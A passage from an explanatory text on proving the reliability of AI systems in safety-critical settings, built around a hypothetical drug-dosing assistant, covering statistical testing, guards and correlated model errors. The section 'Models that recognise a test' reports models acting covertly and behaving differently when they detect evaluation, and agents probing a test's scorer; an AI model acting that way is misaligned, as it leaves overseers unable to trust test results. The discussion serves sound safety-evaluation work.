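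| Not covered | Harmful doses below the maximum, doses that are too low, and several orders that are dangerous together |
| Repeat the proof when | Anyone changes the check, the format of the table or the compiler |

As with a hazard analysis, somebody has to keep each assumption true. For example, a hospital might give its emergency department a faster way to send orders, without realising that it bypasses the check. The proof would still be valid and the file would look the same.

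## Testing, and how much reliability a test record can show

With a proven check in place, the hypothetical dosing assistant would still cause 36.5 seriously harmful orders a year, but that figure was an assumption. To replace it with evidence, somebody has to run the assistant on many cases and count how often it fails. Testing requires only a way to recognise a harmful dose, not a precise statement of the right dose for every patient. It also exercises the whole system, including the network. But it covers only the cases tested, so any claim about other cases depends on statistics.

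### The rule of three

Suppose that every order has the same small chance p of doing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that n orders in a row do no harm is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible after n harmless orders, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

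p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 harmless orders, for example, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 1,000 does serious harm. This means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of seeing 3,000 harmless orders in a row would be less than 5%. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the assistant is safe enough.

The assistant's target is at most one seriously harmful order in ten million, so to pass it needs 30 million orders without serious harm, or 300 days of full traffic. If one order in the test does serious harm, it needs about 47 million orders in total. The last two columns show how likely the assistant is to pass if its true rate of serious harm is lower than the target.

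| Harmful orders allowed | Orders needed | Days of full traffic | Chance of passing if twice as safe as the target | Chance if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 million | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47.4 million | 474 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63.0 million | 630 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant that is twice as safe as it needs to be will therefore probably fail all three tests. Passing requires either a much safer system or a much longer test.

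The developer also has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it instead plans to stop after 30 million orders if none does harm, and to continue to 47.4 million if one does. An assistant exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The test therefore gives about 92% confidence, not 95%.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the airliners' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

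In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to this standard. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. With ten copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

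Even when developers fix the bugs they find, testing a program until it reaches the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate from a program's improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

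Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

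They also derived a simple rule for what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. This observer must see a billion failure-free hours to be even 50% sure of another billion.

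The one exception Butler and Finelli found is a system that receives few inputs, each taking little time to test, so testers can get through a lifetime of use quickly. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 16 months.

The dosing assistant resembles the second kind. If a computer could simulate an order in a tenth of a second, 30 million orders would take 35 days on one machine and less than nine hours on a hundred. Cheaper computing has made such tests practical for many systems. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this but said that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judgement of each result can be trusted. They also complained that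 others had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety equipment standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its strictest level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

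### Miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

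Measuring the rate takes more testing than showing that it lies below a limit. To know the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, testers need to see about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, failures. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. At its target rate, the dosing assistant would need to process 960 million orders, which is about 26 years of full traffic, and 96 patients would die or suffer lasting injury in that time.

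A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. The contributor is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, and Waymo's had covered almost 275 million miles by June 2026. But the larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles, and running 100,000 cars with passengers is no longer a test before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that gauging the cars' safety accurately could be impossible until a great many of them are on the road.

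### What has to be true for the sum to work

The rule of three is valid only under conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby call very demanding. Testers must choose cases at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Every result must be judged correctly. The system must stay the same, and future conditions must be like past ones. Conventional software often violates these conditions, and learned systems violate them more easily.

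A test record can mislead if the test doesn't match the operational profile, the mix of cases in real use. Suppose that patients with failing kidneys account for 2% of real orders, that one in 100,000 of their orders does serious harm, and that the assistant makes no harmful mistakes with anyone else. Its overall rate of serious harm is then one in five million orders, twice the limit. A test of 30 million orders with the right mix of patients would produce about six harmful ones and almost certainly expose the problem. But if these patients made up only 0.2% of the test, the assistant would have a 55% chance of producing none. A conventional calculator might use the same formula for every patient, but a network may do well on common cases and badly on rare ones. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which reports on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that any new patient may differ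 from the data behind a medical model.

Test results are hard to judge correctly when nobody can write down the right answer. A pharmacist reviewing 20 orders an hour would need 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years of full-time work, to review 30 million orders. The developer will probably have to automate the judging. Missed failures are then a worse problem than false alarms, which people can review. If the automated judge misses a random half of the harmful orders, the developer needs 60 million clean orders instead of 30 million. If it always misses the same kind of harmful order, for instance because it uses the same out-of-date dose table as the assistant, testing more orders will not reveal that kind.

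Some published tests contain errors, such as wrong answer keys. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a simulated customer service test called τ-bench, but left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found such errors in them. The AI agents' confidence matched their performance better without the faulty tasks, because wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

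The requirement for an unchanged system conflicts with how companies develop AI products. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that IEC 61508 allows engineers to use statistics from past operation only for exactly the same software. If the developer updates the dosing assistant every four weeks, each version handles 2.8 million orders. Even a record with no failures then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 930,000, more than ten times the target. Combining the orders from eleven versions would be valid only if none of the updates could have made the assistant worse, and nobody can tell that from a change in millions of weights.

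A test record also predicts reliability only if future use resembles the test. Suppose a new drug arrives after the test and soon accounts for 1% of orders, and one in 10,000 orders for it does serious harm. That drug alone would cause one seriously harmful order per million orders overall, ten times the target, however good the test record was. A learned system may produce a plausible dose for a drug that was not in its training data, whereas a program with a fixed list of drugs would reject the order.

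### Models that recognise a test

Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that the more aware the models were of being tested, the less often they acted covertly, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

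The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was a more extreme case of a test influencing the behaviour it was meant to measure. In METR's view, the agents were mainly investigating the test's scorer.

A test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model recognises 90% of its tests and never does anything harmful in those. Only the other 10% are informative, so 30 million clean tests provide as much evidence as 3 million that the model didn't recognise. If it recognised every test, the record would provide no evidence of safety.

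This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a model may have learned to be more careful with text that looks like an exam question. A narrow dosing network that receives only numbers may have no way to distinguish a test from real use, but an assistant that reads doctors' notes might detect that 500 invented patients all have the same writing style. One remedy is to run the assistant in "shadow mode", in which it receives copies of real records and works out doses, but clinicians treat the patients without seeing its orders. The inputs are then real, but nobody receives the assistant's doses, so the judge has to predict which of them would have done harm.

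### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's observer began with no opinion about the system, but engineers usually know something about how it works. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with a test record.

In their version, two numbers, a and b, represent the observer's prior belief, and the chance of a further time t without failure becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

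With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the formula for the observer with no opinion. If a stays at 1, b works like credit for clean testing that the observer has not seen. A developer could claim credit for 20 million orders because the previous version had a good record, then test the new one on only 10 million. But the credit has to be justified, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In one of their examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before testing starts.

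Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst starts by stating how confident she is that the system has no faults. If she is 95% confident, the other 5% covers the cases where the system has a fault, and for these she assumes the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. That rate is somewhere in the middle, because tests would probably have exposed a fault with a high failure rate, and one with a very low rate would seldom matter later. In their example, n hours of testing without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely, whereas an observer with no prior opinion could expect only another n hours, with even odds.

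In this example, most of the reassurance comes from the 95% confidence the analyst had before testing. After n hours without a failure, the worst possible failure rate gives about a 3.6% chance of a failure in the next 10n hours, while the observer with no opinion would put that chance at 91%. But the analyst would have put it at 5% at most before any tests, so the tests only reduced her figure from 5% to 3.6%.

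That 95% is hard to justify from a good track record alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes in a row on sufficiently similar products.

A learned system poses a more basic difficulty, because nobody would claim to be 95% confident that a large neural network contains no faults when its developers expect it to be wrong sometimes. The method suits the hand-written dosing check much better, because the check's proof is a reason to believe that it has no faults. Kaindl and Kramer suggested another source of confidence for networks, an upper limit on the error rate calculated from the training data and the model's complexity. In 2020 they reported that even promising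 limits of this kind were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

### Building up a record in use

Prior confidence also makes it possible to start with a small fleet. An aircraft system may need to work for a billion hours over the life of the whole fleet, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that these fly 100,000 hours in total. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough for that year. The first year's record then supports more flying in the second year, and so on, a process they call bootstrapping.

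Suppose a first group of hospitals will send 3.65 million orders a year through the dosing check, so the developer tests it on 365,000 beforehand. If the first year passes without a failure, that record supports 36.5 million orders in the second, the full traffic of all the hospitals. A failure would interrupt this sequence, and so would any change to the check, because the record covers only the old version.

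Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when there is justified confidence at the outset, but notes that the first users still face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and respond that the estimated risk must be tolerable from the first day. Failure-free experience then lowers the estimate further.

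This answer works only if the evidence available on the first day shows that the risk is tolerable. Otherwise, a developer could call any early release "bootstrapping" and use the first patients to test whether it was safe. Even when the initial risk is tolerable, the hospitals that go first should know that they are relying on less evidence than later ones will have.

### Capability and reliability

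An AI system can become much better at a task without becoming much more dependable. Suppose two assistants each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, whatever the task. Over five runs of each task, the first succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the second on only 59%. A hospital could exclude the tenth kind of task from the first assistant's work, but it couldn't prevent the second's failures this way because they can occur on any kind of task.

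Rabanser and colleagues measured differences of this kind in AI agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The cleaned version of τ-bench has 26 tasks in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. The researchers used 12 metrics, grouped into four dimensions.

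| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Ran every task five times | Low for success and failure in all models; agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20% | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but sensitivity to rewording varied a great deal |
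| Predictability (3 metrics) | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Stated confidence came closer to actual success in recent models; telling successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2 metrics) | Used a language model to look for broken rules and grade their severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

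Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

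The way the score is constructed may make progress look slower than it was. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five of its attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds on four scores only 0.36. A weak early model can therefore score well by failing consistently. Most models were also close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the low consistency of the newest models is a problem for anyone who wants to use them unsupervised.

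The study also shows that benchmarks fall far short of demonstrating the dosing assistant's target reliability. Five runs of 165 tasks make 825 attempts. If an agent passed all of them, the rule of three would support a claim that its failure rate is below about one in 275. Even that claim would be too strong, because five attempts at one task are not five independent samples of real use.

### Time horizons

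METR uses a measure called the time horizon to summarise what AI agents can do. It gives agents tasks that take a skilled person different lengths of time, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model of how these figures relate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

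S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task it can complete with probability q is h × log₂(1/q). A 50% horizon of 16 hours would give these results.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

A failure rate of one in ten million would correspond to a task that takes a person about eight milliseconds. No such task exists, and nobody should extrapolate the model that far, but the result shows why we can learn almost nothing about rare failures from a long time horizon.

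METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in spring 2026 and measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. From that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, well above the measured value. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and if the true 50% horizon is longer, the gap is even wider.

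One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The combined 50% horizon is then about 13.8 hours and the 80% horizon about 2.8 hours, a ratio similar to the one METR measured. The constant-hazard model might be roughly right for each kind of task and still overestimate reliability on the mixture. A test on the kind of task a system will be used for would be much more informative than either horizon.

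Time horizons also count all failures equally. An agent may fail a task by stopping to ask for help or by deleting a hospital's records. Pan and colleagues would consider it reliable behaviour for a system to recognise that its reasoning is incomplete and pass the case to a person. A safety test therefore needs its own definition of failure.

### Planning a test and reporting it

The developer of the dosing assistant could plan a test as follows.

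1. Write down the claim. It should name the harm, the highest acceptable rate, the confidence level, and the hospitals, patients and drugs it covers. Pan and colleagues treat a reliability claim as meaningless without a definition of failure, a set of operating conditions and evidence.

2. Choose the number of orders and the number of failures allowed before the test begins. If the developer believes that the assistant is ten times safer than its target, it might choose 47.4 million orders with one failure allowed, which gives the assistant a 92% chance of passing. If the developer believes it is only twice as safe, it should expect to fail and improve the assistant first.

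3. Take the cases from real use, for example in shadow mode, and compare the mix of patients and drugs with the hospitals' records. Extra tests on rare groups, such as patients with failing kidneys, are valuable, but the developer should report them separately or weight them by how common those patients are.

4. Test the judge. The developer can hide known harmful orders among the others and see how many the judge finds. If it finds 90%, a test that allows no failures needs about 33 million orders instead of 30 million. The hidden orders should include kinds that the judge's designers did not think of, so somebody else should choose them.

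5. Fix the version, including the model, the prompts, the dose table and the software around them. Decide in advance which changes would require a new test.

6. Report every run, including any that the developer stopped early, along with every failure and every order it excluded. The result might read: "Version 3.2 processed 47.4 million orders from 60 hospitals in shadow mode. The judge found one that would have done serious harm. With 95% confidence, the rate is below one in ten million, provided that the judge misses no harmful orders and that future orders resemble these."

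Readers of such reports can look for signs of a weaker result. One is a failure count given without the number of orders, since "no serious incidents in six months" could describe ten million orders or ten thousand. Another is a low confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. At that level, fewer than 7 million orders without a failure would appear to meet the dosing target, although an assistant whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

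A test record is also suspect if developers have repeatedly used the test set to improve the system. The assistant may have adapted to those cases, so its record on them is no longer a fair sample of how it will do on new ones. Reporting a high average score instead of a count of harmful failures is suspicious too, because an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time could cause anywhere from zero to a thousand serious injuries in every million orders.

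A developer may also fix each failure and then leave it out of the count. Suppose the assistant processes 29 million orders without harm and then issues one that would have killed a patient. The developer retrains it and runs another million orders, all harmless. The developer may then report 30 million orders with "no unresolved failures". But the retrained assistant has processed only one million orders, which supports an upper limit on its failure rate of about one in 333,000.

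## Guards, redundancy and shared failures

Few developers will test a learned system on 30 million orders without changing it. They can require less of the learned part if another component, called a guard, catches most of its mistakes before anyone gets hurt. The guard checks the learned part's output and can block or replace it, as the hand-written dose check does. How much a guard helps depends on how many mistakes it catches, and especially on whether it tends to fail in the same cases as the part it checks.

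### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a design for using a controller that engineers cannot fully trust. For a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, the design would have four parts.

1. A capable controller flies the drone. It can be a neural network about which nobody has proved anything.
2. A monitor repeatedly compares the drone's position and speed with a safety condition.
3. A fallback controller does one simple thing, such as braking to a hover. Because it is so simple, engineers can prove how it behaves.
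4. A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over.

The switching rule has to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the drone is flying at 20 metres a second towards the edge of its area, and the fallback can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It then needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But switching at 40 metres may be too late, because the monitor checks only every half second and the capable controller could speed the drone up between checks. If the controller can add 4 metres a second every second, the drone could be 10.5 metres closer to the edge by the next check and flying at 22 metres a second. It would then need another 48.4 metres to stop. So the fallback must take over at the current check if the edge is less than 58.9 metres away.

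In general, the capable controller may stay in charge only if the fallback could recover from every situation that might arise before the next check. Working out those situations is called reachability analysis. This caution means the fallback sometimes intervenes when the capable controller would have turned in time. Checking ten times a second would reduce the switching distance to about 44 metres.

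The same rule applies to the invented dosing assistant. Its fallback can withhold the next dose but cannot remove a drug already in a patient's body. If a patient has 250 mg in her body and the limit is 400 mg, the guard must stop a 200 mg order before a nurse gives the dose, even though her current level is safe.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose applying Simplex to machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and much image-reading software. The foundation model helps turn camera images and other data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, which ordinary software can check, but it does not control the machine directly. The monitor can reject or change a single action, which is called shielding, or hand control to the fallback. Zheng and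 colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the model may propose anything but can act only while the safety conditions hold.

Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not show how well the whole design works. It acknowledges that monitors cannot check safety conditions that depend on things no sensor can observe, or that take too long to calculate while the machine is moving. It also acknowledges that a threshold chosen from test results, such as how uncertain the model may be before the fallback takes over, is only as good as the tests.

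### What a guard adds

Without the check on the maximum dose, the dosing assistant's model would cause 365 seriously harmful orders a year, or one in 100,000. The check reduces this to 36.5. A broader guard that also considered kidney function and recent doses might miss only 1% of the model's errors, which would leave 3.65 a year and meet the target.

The calculation multiplies the model's error rate by the share of those errors that the guard misses. A developer can easily get that share wrong. They might plant random errors among the orders, find that the guard misses 1% of them, and use that figure. But the model's real errors are not random. If the developer trained the model and the guard on the same patient records, both may do badly with the same unusual patients. Suppose the guard misses 20% of the model's real errors. The hospitals then see 73 seriously harmful orders a year, twenty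 times the target, although the model makes no more errors than before and the guard still passes its test.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. They usually quantify it with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes to Fleming and calls the default method in standards such as IEC 61508. Beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause that disables the whole group, and the method treats the rest as independent. For the dosing assistant, beta is the share of the model's errors that the guard is certain to miss for the same reason the model made them. The results below assume that the guard also misses 1% of the rest.

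| Beta | Errors missed for a shared reason | Other errors missed | Seriously harmful orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 1% | 3.65 | 3.61 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 18.25 | 3.47 | 21.7 |
| 19.2% | 70.1 | 2.9 | 73 |

A beta of only 1% doubles the harm. In the last row, a guard that caught all the other errors would still let 70 through, so the developer would gain almost nothing by improving the guard in general and has to find out what the two components share.

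A guard simple enough to have no faults avoids this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "possibly perfect". A perfect guard cannot fail together with the model, so the developer needs to estimate only the chance that the guard has a fault. Suppose a proof and careful review reduce that chance to 1%. Even if a faulty guard would miss all 365 errors, the expected number of missed errors is 1% of 365, or 3.65. This is an average over the developer's doubt about whether the guard has a fault, because the hospitals would probably see none of these errors but might see all of them. The estimate also covers only errors that break the guard's rule. A learned guard does not qualify, because its failures are too easy to find, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023).

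### Programs that failed together

The idea that separately made components fail independently is older than machine learning. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write their own version of a program without consulting one another, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. The best-known test of whether such versions fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which reported on 27 versions of one program.

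Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the versions. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested 28th version.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

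Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that were easy to have. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programmers from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or classroom.

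Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested one small application, and that their result did not mean N-version programming never works. The experiment still caused a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students argued that it had used a casual process with too little testing, and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. They also said that in their own experiments they had rarely found identical faults in different versions.

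Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They added that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 versions developed under a more controlled process and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the narrow question of independence.

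Voting still helped, reducing the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual rates would have implied an improvement of more than 600 times, so a developer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

One of the critics also argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if most versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson objected that giving no answer is also a failure. Who is right depends on whether the system can do something safe when the versions disagree. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a persistent disagreement disconnected the system, because the crew could land without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs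 disagreed. If two dosing programs disagree, a hospital can usually ask a pharmacist, so the main danger is that both programs give the same wrong dose.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

The cost of writing several versions used to discourage people from trying this method. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Developers also use one language model to check another, but the two may make the same mistakes.

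*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average they agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time instead of the expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using the two most accurate models does not ensure that they will catch each other's mistakes.

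Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A language model that checks the dosing assistant could approve a wrong dose for the same reason.

Taking a vote among many models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 language models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. Statistical models fitted to the failures of pairs of language models predicted only seven to nine such problems. Measuring pairs can therefore underestimate how often a whole group fails.

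Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and accurate models give the right answer most often. That could explain part of the pattern among these models, though probably not all of it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents on tasks instead of exam questions. In its main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and a program checked whether each had followed its rules. When both agents used the same model, one failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant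 difference.

These agents failed far more often than a hospital would accept, and an error can also pass from one agent to the next during a handoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited. A beta factor from these experiments is therefore unsuitable for a hospital's calculation, but the experiments do show that zero would be a very poor estimate.

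Adding more checkers also soon brings little extra benefit. If the correlation between any two is ρ, then n checkers are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which nine language models from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

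The component that combines the votes can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives a formula for three agents and a voter. Suppose each agent is wrong in one case in 100, a tenth of those errors have a shared cause, and the voter fails once in 1,000 cases. In 100,000 cases, the voter causes about 100 failures, shared errors cause another 100, and independent errors by two agents in the same case cause about 24. Adding more agents of the same kind would reduce only the failures from independent errors.

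### Where guards stop working

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between guards that engineers can assure by conventional means and guards that themselves depend on machine learning. The drone's guard is the first kind, since an ordinary navigation system can supply the drone's position. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually only a learned system can supply.

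In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never established a path for her. A guard that used the same software to predict her path would have had the same problem. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that if a pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, the car can hit her even when every later step is logically correct.

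Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to arrange the parts.

| Arrangement | What it can assure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and control alone | Nothing to a high standard | Nothing catches an error |
| Add a guard that uses the same picture of the surroundings | Still nothing to a high standard | An object missing from the picture is missing for the guard too |
| Build that picture from two different perception systems | Weak assurance | Nobody can show that the two miss different objects |
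| Add a conventional emergency backup, such as automatic braking | The hazards that the backup covers | It may act abruptly, too often or not at all |

The emergency backup is the only part that supports a strong safety claim, but its coverage is limited. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They recommend combining the layers, which is called defence in depth. Nuclear plants do this with an ordinary control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system that most of the safety claim depends on. The second layer is useful even if nobody can measure its reliability precisely, because it makes emergency shutdowns rarer.

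Sometimes it is easier to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track. The bus would not then need to recognise pedestrians in traffic, and a much simpler guard would be enough.

A guard also needs a safe action to take when it finds an error. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and withholding a drug can kill a patient who needs it. Suppose that the dosing guard wrongly blocks 1% of orders, or 365,000 a year, and that the delay does serious harm in one case in 100,000. The guard would then cause 3.65 seriously harmful delays a year. If the target covered delays as well as wrong orders, these delays alone would use up the entire allowance. A developer who reports only the errors that a guard catches omits the harm done by wrongly blocking orders.

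Other harms cannot be turned into a rule that a simple guard can check. A program can compare a dose with a limit, but it cannot easily determine whether a chatbot's answer will lead a frightened patient to stop her treatment. Even "maintain a safe distance", an example from Zheng and colleagues, has no precise meaning without the speed, the weather and the type of road. In such cases, developers often use another language model as the guard. It may catch many bad answers, but the developer must then assure a second learned component, which may miss the same errors as the first.

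### Two places to put the effort

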